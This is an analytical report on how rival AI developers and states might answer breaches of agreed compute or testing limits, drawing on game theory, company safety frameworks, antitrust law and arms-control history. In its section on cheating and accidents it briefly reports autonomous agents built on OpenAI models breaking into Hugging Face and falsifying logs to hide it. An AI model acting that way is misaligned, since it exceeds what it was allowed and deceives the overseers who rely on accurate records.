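# How AI developers and states model a rival's response to a breach of an agreed compute or testing limit

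## What a breach is and how a party can answer it

AI developers are the companies and state programmes that build the most capable AI systems. Rival developers could agree to cap the computing power each of them uses, or not to release a system until it has passed certain tests. Each party has to predict what the others will do if someone breaks the agreement. That prediction affects whether it signs and whether it later complies.

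Writers disagree about how rivals will respond to a breach. Some think that a prompt response will deter breaches. Others think that rivals will misread one another and retaliate when no breach has occurred, or that most breaches will go unanswered because responding would also hurt the party that responds. A further group holds that the response has to be coercion from outside the agreement, such as sabotage of a rival's data centres. No binding treaty on AI computing power exists, so there are no breaches of one to study, and much of the argument on every side draws on game theory and the history of nuclear arms control.

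A breach here means conduct that exceeds or evades an agreed limit, whether deliberate, accidental or disputed. The definition is broad because the party that must respond often cannot tell at first which kind of breach it faces.

### What the limits would count

Progress in current AI comes from better algorithms and from large numbers of specialised chips. Chips are harder to hide than algorithms, which a person can memorise and take elsewhere, because chips are expensive, come from a concentrated supply chain, and are needed in the thousands to train a leading model. Mainly for this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, build their proposed US-China treaty around computing power ("compute"). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt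 the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under the treaty, inspectors would find chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, whistleblower reports and short-notice inspections.

A compute limit caps the computing power used for AI. One version, the training-compute threshold, counts all the arithmetic used to train a single model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Speed doesn't affect the count, so a run of 10^24 operations is the same size whether it takes a month on a big cluster or two years on a small one. Engineers estimate the total for an ordinary language model by multiplying the number of adjustable parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion fragments comes to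 about 10^24 operations.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. By the estimates they cite, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have prohibited both.

An agreement could instead cap the number of chips in one cluster. Inspectors can count chips more easily than operations, but they learn little from the count about how the chips are used, since the same chips that train a new model can also run an old one for customers. Both kinds of limit are proxies for capability, which is what the parties care about. Because algorithms improve, a model trained with 10^24 operations some years from now may be much more capable than one trained with the same number today.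 Scher and colleagues accept this and would also restrict some research on algorithms.

"Testing limit" means nearly opposite things in nuclear agreements and in AI. In nuclear agreements, it restricts the tests themselves. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. In AI, a testing limit bars a developer from training, running or releasing a system until it has passed agreed tests, and the developer breaches the limit by going ahead without them. The difference matters when reasoning from one case to the other, because seismographs in other countries can detect a large underground explosion, whereas a skipped safety test produces no such signal and an inspector would have to find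 the gap in the developer's records.

### Cheating, accidents and loopholes

Suppose two states have adopted the 10^24 threshold, and one of them builds an undeclared data centre and trains a model five times over the limit. That is a deliberate breach. If the state's aim is to win a decisive advantage before others can answer, the breach is also a breakout, the case that worries arms controllers most.

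But the same overshoot could have more ordinary causes. An engineer might restart a failed run without anyone adding the two totals together, or a company might misreport to its own government, which then passes the error on in good faith. An AI system might also do something that nobody ordered. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recalls a case in which nearly 700 autonomous agents, built with OpenAI models, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. From outside, that would be hard to distinguish from an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA interviewed, divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. The distinction is sensible, but the victim has to make it with incomplete evidence.

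Ambiguous cases arise when the parties agree about the facts but disagree about the rule. For example, if a developer takes a model from before the agreement and trains it further, the parties may disagree about whether the old computation counts towards the total. They may also disagree about whether to count the computation an older model uses to write training data for a new one. Good drafting can settle questions like these in advance, though probably not all of them.

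A party can also exceed a limit in ways that are technically legal. A developer might train several models just below the threshold and combine them, or move the work to a country that never signed. Something similar happened with American export controls, although these are one state's rules rather than an agreement. The US restricted which advanced chips Chinese buyers could purchase, so Chinese organisations rented computing power in overseas data centres instead. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes how the US Commerce Department moved against the renting too in November 2026. The usual answer to a loophole is to rewrite the rule, but in a bilateral agreement that requires the consent of the party using the loophole.

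Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to the limit. It can produce a false alarm, which is evidence of a breach when none has occurred. Even when the evidence is accurate, a state can have a misperception, which is a wrong belief about what the rival did or why. For example, the state may correctly detect a large training run but mistake an accounting error for a breakout.

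### The possible answers

A party that believes its rival has exceeded the limit can do any of the following, in rough order of severity:

1. Ignore the breach and go on complying.
2. Query it in private, and give the rival a chance to explain or put things right.
3. Accuse the rival in public.
4. Demand an inspection of the site or of the training records.
5. Match the breach, by training a model of similar size or resuming the work that the agreement had stopped.
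6. Punish beyond it, for instance with sanctions or a chip embargo, or by exceeding the limit further than the rival did.
7. Withdraw from the agreement.
8. Disable the rival's programme through cyberattack, sabotage or force.

The order is only rough. A quiet request for an inspection may be milder than a public accusation, and withdrawal with six months' notice may hurt less than an embargo. But matching the breach is a real escalation from demanding an inspection, because a party that asks, accuses or inspects is still keeping to the limit itself. Once it matches the breach, both sides are doing what the agreement was meant to prevent.

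Proposals and models tend to cover only part of this list. Scher and colleagues name sanctions and visa bans. They would also have the coalition disrupt the development of superintelligence "if needed", a response that belongs near the bottom of the list. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) allows the injured party to keep waiting or restart its own programme after it discovers a secret advance. These choices correspond to ignoring and matching in the terms above. Such formal results are of little use to a diplomat who is choosing between a private query and a public accusation.

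Parties can also choose a policy before any breach occurs. Reciprocity means answering restraint with restraint and a breach with a comparable measure. Under a trigger strategy, which is harsher, a party keeps to the limit until it observes a breach, then stops complying for a set time or for good. A forgiving strategy leaves some observed breaches unanswered so that cooperation can recover from error. Any of these can give way to escalation, in which each response is more severe than the last.

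International law gives an injured state two main ways to respond. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the other party to suspend or terminate it. A breach is material if the offender repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose, so a small overshoot caused by bad bookkeeping might not qualify. The injured state must normally give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. The second response is the countermeasure, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, set out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may temporarily stop performing an obligation it owes to the wrongdoer to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve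 force. A chip embargo that broke a trade agreement could perhaps meet these conditions, but the ban on force rules out bombing a data centre. Both responses require a legal obligation between states, which neither a company's pledge nor an informal understanding between two presidents creates.

### Why each side is tempted

The table shows the incentive to breach, using payoffs from Gan's model of two rival countries considering a pause in AI development. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

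| | B keeps to the limit | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A breaches | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Both countries do better under mutual restraint (2.5 each) than in a race (1.0 each). If B keeps to the limit, A gets 2.5 by complying and 3.2 by breaching, a gain of 0.7. If B breaches, A gets 0.6 by complying and 1.0 by breaching, a gain of 0.4. A therefore does better by breaching whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both breach and end up in a race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies the term to the AI race.

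However, A gets 3.2 only if nobody answers the breach. If B discovers the breach in time and resumes its own programme, A gets 1.0, which is 1.5 less than it would have got by complying. B also does better by resuming, because its payoff rises from 0.6 to 1.0. B's threatened restart is therefore a credible response, one that the injured party would still prefer to carry out once the breach has happened. B has to restart within the response window, the time after a breach begins in which an answer can still prevent a decisive advantage.

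In the table's terms, the disagreement about how rivals respond is over which payoff a would-be cheat expects. Someone who trusts in deterrence thinks the cheat expects 1.0 more often than 3.2, or at least often enough to be deterred, while someone who expects silence thinks the cheat can count on 3.2. False alarms do harm because they can push both countries from 2.5 down to 1.0 when neither has cheated. Coercion from outside the agreement leads to outcomes that the table doesn't include.

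Gan calls the numbers illustrative and builds them from assumed values for survival, strategic control, catastrophe risk and cost, so they should not be treated as measurements. The argument needs only their order, but that order is also an assumption. A government that feared a two-sided race more than falling behind would prefer lone restraint to racing, so it would not want to match a breach. A rival that knew this would have little reason to expect a response. The table also leaves out everything between full compliance and full breach, including accidents and loopholes.

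### Where things stood in December 2026

No binding bilateral cap on AI computing power is in force, but there are detailed proposals, including the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted and Plan A from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Gan's summary of Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Both would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Several companies have made voluntary pledges, but these do not bind any government.

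The United States and China held a first round of dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost the same except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Both passages mention exchanging views on risks and benefits, but neither contains a limit of any kind.

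The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could one day contribute to a testing limit, but it would not oblige anyone to pass a test. Bessent had been blunter about restraint in September. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was predicting a rival's behaviour, and the bottom row of the table shows where that prediction leads.

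Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers the use of AI, not its training or release. The governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), and the two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

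The incident channel comes closest to addressing breaches, since a state could use it to make a private query, but its design is not yet settled. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

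## What AI developers say they will do if a rival exceeds a limit

AI companies have described how they would react to rivals in a little more detail than governments have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a voluntary policy that lists dangerous capabilities an AI system might acquire and the safeguards the company intends to have in place by then. All three have used these frameworks to explain what they may do if rivals are less careful.

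The evidence is indirect because none of the three companies has signed a joint compute or testing limit, so a rival that skips a safeguard breaks at most its own policy. Still, a company that reserves the right to relax its safeguards when a rival does has given some indication of how it would respond if a rival broke an agreed testing limit.

### The clauses on rivals

Anthropic's position has changed the most. Until February 2026, it committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it could not. It then dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, records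 a "rather negative" first reaction to the rewrite but notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

In the July 2026 version, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the promise depends on how quickly others, including Chinese developers, can catch up. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it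 does. The third promise is that if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the situation that a breach would create. Suppose several companies are level with one another, all with strong safeguards, and one drops its safeguards. Anthropic would no longer have evidence that all its competitors are careful, which one promise requires, and it wouldn't have the significant lead that the other requires. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and it says it would strongly consider doing so, but a rival can't rely on that as it could on a commitment.

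Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk assessments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve an assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. In that case, Anthropic must also explain in a published Risk Report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, with shorter analyses in between for some new models, so a rival might learn of a change well after Anthropic made it.

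OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards in a given area if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area without comparable protections. The areas are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must then judge that lowering its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

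The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. It could give every developer an excuse to follow the worst one, but as written it limits how far they can follow. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and every company starts at 8. If company A drops to 3, a company with OpenAI's clause may drop to 4 but not to 3. A third company with the same clause must also stay above whichever rival it is responding to, so no company that invokes the clause can end up below company A. This limit would be hard to apply, because a company would have to know its rival's safeguards in some detail to show that its own were better, and no agreed score exists.

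Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' deployments. A careless rival raises that baseline, which may make OpenAI's contribution to risk look smaller. The framework's duty of public acknowledgement applies to formal adjustments, so this more routine influence could be harder for outsiders to see.

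Google DeepMind's clause is the most general of the three, with no list of conditions like OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind recommends certain safeguards for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. It also says that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. The table uses the February 2025 wording, though Google DeepMind has since revised the framework.

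| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival conduct that matters | A competitor closes the gap, or lacks strong safeguards | A rival builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or delegate, on advice; board can reverse | Google's internal safety and compliance councils |
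| Announcement | Explanation in a Risk Report, with redactions | Public acknowledgement of the adjustment | No specific duty to announce a change made because of rivals |
| What remains | Existing safeguards for current models; freedom to pause | Safeguards stronger than the rival's; no meaningful rise in overall risk | No stated minimum tied to rivals' conduct |

All three companies write about their own safeguards, and none commits to taking any action against the rival. They have reserved the right to match a breach, wholly or in part, but haven't promised to query it, demand an inspection or impose a penalty. Anthropic comes closest to a different answer in its security recommendations. It suggests that developers inside a credible industry-wide safety regime don't need to protect their models from theft by one another, but should defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside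 it. A company that left such a regime would therefore give the others a reason to tighten their security.

A developer that ignores its own framework may also face a legal penalty. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still rewrite its framework and then comply with the new version, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not necessarily apply to every document discussed here. Anthropic, for example, says it meets SB 53's requirements through separate compliance frameworks.

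OpenAI may soon replace the text of its 2025 framework. In August 2026 the company reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face and that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was already rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.) OpenAI was still drafting the rules to put this into practice, and no replacement framework seems to have appeared by early December.

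### The pacing pledges

In September 2026 the discussion moved from safeguards to speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. The news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), listed his three steps:

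1. Developers admit third-party evaluators who work inside the company.
2. The industry coordinates on the pace of progress.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Altman's pledge is a small example of one company reciprocating another's restraint. The first step was also the easiest of the three to match, because hosting an evaluator requires a company to give up some secrecy but not to slow its training.

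ETV Bharat, in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to hold back a model. If one large developer thinks each company should decide for itself when to slow down, the others can't assume that it will join a coordinated pause, or that it would regard continuing development as a breach.

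In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage, which gives a company in second place a reason to refuse a limit that the leader finds attractive. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei is sincere, and the objection doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

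On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. If an auditor found that a company had broken the accord, the other signatories would be as free to respond, or to do nothing, as they were before they signed.

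In November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and this time proposed a consequence. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he wants legislation built on five principles. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before selling it and while training it or using it internally. Government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators inside each company would have access similar to an employee's. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would prevent a model from building its own successor without human involvement. Finally, regulators could block the training or deployment of any model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

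Under this scheme, the state would respond to a breach, so rivals would no longer have to punish one another. That would remove much of the guesswork for American companies, provided the regulator acts, but the scheme would not cover developers in countries without such a law.

Anthropic also acted alone, postponing the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training each new model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities. OpenAI had already slowed down in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The company also estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of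 whatever it monitored, which gives some idea of what a competitor could save by skipping it.

These episodes are weak evidence against the simplest prediction from the prisoner's dilemma, that each company races whatever the others do. The delays lasted only weeks, and OpenAI was responding to its own security failures. Neither company stopped because of an agreement, so there was none for a rival to breach. A year-long pause while a competitor visibly pulled ahead would be a much harder test.

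Amodei thinks that restraint can spread without punishment. He says in the essay that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that this happens but points out that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Both effects seem real, but the recruiting mechanism works best for practices that are cheap and visible, and a hard limit on training would not be cheap or visible.

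OpenAI has made its own proposal, which is closer to a testing limit. RBC-Ukraine reports in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, beginning with evidence that they can monitor what their systems do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. One stated purpose is to ensure that caution doesn't hurt companies commercially. RBC-Ukraine mentions no penalty for a company that crosses a threshold without showing adequate safeguards, although the cautious companies would suffer most in that case.

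### What competitors may lawfully do together

If the leading American developers agreed on a limit and one of them broke it, the natural response would be for the others to act together, perhaps by cutting off its access to their cloud services, but US antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who jointly refuse to deal with another company may be running an illegal boycott, and those they harm can sue for three times their losses.

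The closest precedent comes from the 1930s, when the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, a group of clothing manufacturers, agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. The guild inspected shops, audited its members' books, held hearings and imposed fines. It therefore had verification, a procedure for disputes and a credible response, which are most of what an arms controller would want. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941 and held that the boycott would have been unlawful even if copying the designs was itself illegal.

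A safety rationale might not help. In 1978 the Court considered a professional body that had banned its engineers from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the idea that competition could itself be unreasonable and said such arguments belonged before Congress. AI companies would be making a similar argument about competing on speed.

Antitrust law does allow some joint action. Since a 1985 decision about a cooperative of office-supply retailers, courts have judged a group's expulsion of a member by its effects rather than condemning it automatically, unless the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. Expulsion from a safety association would probably be easier to defend than a joint refusal to supply computing power. Companies may also lobby together for a law. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the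 federal government can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give participants a defence against antitrust claims, so it could authorise companies to enforce a limit jointly.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* links to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had discussed AI safety for weeks, and that critics accused them and SpaceXAI of slowing progress. In the article itself, OpenAI recommends solving collective action problems through international standards, which would put governments in charge of the rules.

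Each company may still respond on its own. If A breaches the limit and B independently decides to resume training, B has made an ordinary business decision, and so has C if it follows. The three frameworks provide for this kind of response. Antitrust law therefore discourages companies from penalizing the offender but leaves each free to abandon the limit on its own.

### More than two companies

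If A exceeds a limit and B resumes in response, B punishes only A when they are the sole parties, but in a five-party agreement B also harms C, D and E, who have done nothing wrong, and may give them a reason to leave too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of chain in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a riot in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does.

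Suppose five companies have agreed to a compute limit, and A breaches it. B will leave the agreement once one other company has left, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. A's breach leads B to leave, then C, D and E follow in turn, and the agreement collapses. If B's threshold is two instead of one, however, the other four companies keep complying, because B and C would leave only after a second departure, and D and E only after more.

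The average threshold among the four has risen only from 2.5 to 2.75, but the result has changed from total collapse to a single breach. A survey that found the companies "fairly committed" on average would not distinguish the two cases. It also matters whose threshold changes. If B's threshold had stayed the same and E had instead resolved to stay whatever happened, the others would still have left and E would have complied alone.

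False alarms also have different effects in a group. Under the original thresholds, B leaves if it wrongly concludes that A has exceeded the limit. C stays if it knows that A has complied, because it counts only B's departure. But if C has seen the same misleading evidence, it also counts A's supposed breach and leaves, and D and E follow. A mistake by one company may therefore do limited damage, while the same mistake in a shared report could end the agreement.

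Read literally, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors lapses after one defection, because it requires evidence about all of them. OpenAI's clause can also be triggered by a single developer. Both companies therefore have a formal threshold of one defection, like B in the first version of the example. But the clauses permit a change without requiring it, and OpenAI's would allow only a partial retreat. A company may also tolerate one breach by a small competitor but none by its closest rival, and a single threshold can't represent that difference. The example shows that small differences in patience can be decisive, and nobody outside the companies knows how patient they are.

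### Models in which firms punish one another

The threshold example assumes that companies respond to a breach by leaving. The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have studied what happens if companies can punish the offender instead. Their models use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more rather than calculate the best one in advance. The modeller works out which strategy spreads.

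*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) sets up the basic race, in which pairs of firms compete to be first to a large prize. A firm that skips safety precautions moves *s* times as fast as one that takes them, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

When the prize is close and large enough to outweigh all other income, a firm's earnings can be measured by the prize's value per unit of time, taken as 1 for a firm that wins at the careful speed. Two careful firms each win half the time, so each earns 1/2. A careless firm always beats a careful one and earns *s*(1 − *p*) on average, while the careful firm earns nothing. Two careless firms each earn half of *s*(1 − *p*).

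If *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, firms do better as a group when everyone is careful. But carefulness spreads by imitation only if careful firms earn more than careless ones in an evenly mixed population. That requires 1/2 to exceed *s*(1 − *p*) plus half of *s*(1 − *p*), which is true only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Suppose carelessness makes a firm 50 per cent faster, so that *s* is 1.5. In the model, once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 per cent, the group does better if every firm is careful, but firms tend to become careful by themselves only above about 78 per cent. Between those figures, they race even though they would all be better off if none of them did. Below 33 per cent, forcing every firm to be careful would reduce the group's earnings.

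In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos (2021) let a careful firm punish a careless rival by slowing it down, which also slows the careful firm. Suppose, for illustration, that the careful firm moves at speed 1 and the careless one at 1.5. If the careful firm gives up 0.2 to slow its rival by 0.8, the speeds become 0.8 and 0.7, and the careful firm wins. If it slows its rival by only 0.4, the careless firm still leads by 1.1 to 0.8, and the careful firm has given up speed without taking the lead. In the model, punishment can bring about safe conduct when it slows the rival enough relative to how much it slows the punisher. It can also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the group, which the researchers call over-regulation. Rewards for careful firms avoid that problem in several of the scenarios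 they study.

*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), by Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, models firms that choose whether to make a binding promise to be careful. Only firms that break such a promise face a penalty, from either the other firms or an institution. This produced good outcomes for the group in every version of the short race that the paper examines. Firms find it worthwhile to commit when the danger is high and remain free to move fast when it is low.

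The last result offers the pacing pledges only limited support, because it depends largely on a penalty and the September pledges include none. The models also leave out how a real company would slow a rival down. Competitors that jointly used the most obvious methods, such as withholding chips or cloud services, would risk violating antitrust law. That leaves the version in which an institution imposes the penalty, which is close to what Amodei proposed in November.

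Other assumptions limit what the models can establish about AI. In the basic race, a disaster ruins only the careless firm, whereas the disasters that motivate AI limits could harm everyone. The models rank outcomes for the group by the firms' earnings and leave out the public. They also assume that punishers know whom to punish, which in practice would require auditing each company's computing first. And imitation in a large population is an odd way to describe a handful of companies whose executives watch one another closely and plan years ahead. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu and colleagues, including Han, 2022) relaxes one assumption by giving some firms far more influence than others. This reduces the conflict between individual and collective interest, especially when the most connected firms lead. If that carries over to AI, the conduct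 of two or three leading developers matters more than how many developers sign an agreement.

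## The case that a prompt response deters breaches

The AI companies' clauses describe how each would change its own safeguards after a rival's lapse. Supporters of deterrence focus on the earlier point when the rival is deciding whether to cheat. They argue that a rival that expects a quick and damaging response will keep to the limit, so nobody will have to carry out the threat.

The classic statement of this argument comes from Fred Iklé, who was then writing for RAND and later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Around 1960, the American debate on arms control concentrated on how to detect violations, which Iklé thought was only half the problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), he warned that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh what it gains by cheating. He made the same case to a wider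 audience in the *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection—What?* (Iklé, 1961).

On this view, even near-certain detection won't stop a government that thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the response. In an AI agreement, a state might absorb a chip embargo by stockpiling chips before it cheats, or discourage one by threatening to cut off exports that the other parties need. Strategists were still making the point in January 2026, when the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, published "The Fallacy of 'Deterrence by Detection'", an essay about aggression rather than treaty breaches.

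### What a cheat has to fear

Iklé considered four consequences of being caught: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the balance, and measures that go beyond restoring it. The defence analyst Brad Roberts summarised and reassessed his argument forty years later in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001).

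Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly and its disapproval seldom leads to anything that hurts the violator. He saw some use for political and economic sanctions but thought they would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, who need more deterring. Sanctions are also hard to keep up. By the time a government discovers a violation, it may have other long-term policies that seem more promising than punishing something already done. He doubted that sanctions would work without military measures behind them.

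Restorative measures would put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. If a rival had secretly tested a new warhead, for example, the injured country would resume its own tests. Iklé thought this was a weak deterrent and summed up the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheat gets ahead if nobody notices or responds, and otherwise both sides return to the competition they would have had without an agreement.

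Iklé put more hope in punitive measures. He argued that after a proven violation, the injured country would see its rival differently, give up on negotiated restraint and arm more heavily than before. The cheat would then have to consider that it could end up militarily worse off in the long run. But the threat works only if the injured country is visibly ready to make the "double sacrifice", as Iklé called it, of spending more on defence and risking a sharper arms race. He doubted that democracies could do this against the Soviet Union.

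By 2001, as Roberts pointed out, governments had many more tools. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, several with inspectors or a standing commission to handle complaints. Sanctions had become more precise, and the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said they were instrumental in moving North Korea towards a nuclear deal in the 1990s.

Roberts also found a difficulty that Iklé had not faced, because he was writing mainly about a nuclear test ban. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and saw little value in having them, so if Russia violated the ban, the United States would not restore the balance by building its own. An AI agreement could have the same difficulty. A government that signed because it thought very large training runs were dangerous would not want to answer a forbidden run with another.

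Roberts concluded that the problem had hardly changed since 1961. Some states still signed agreements intending to cheat, and there were few examples of violators returning to compliance without a change of regime. This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because every proven violation is a case in which deterrence failed, and the record omits governments that considered cheating and decided against it. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* later examined Iklé's question through four historical cases and has the same limitation.

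### Deterrence as a repeated game

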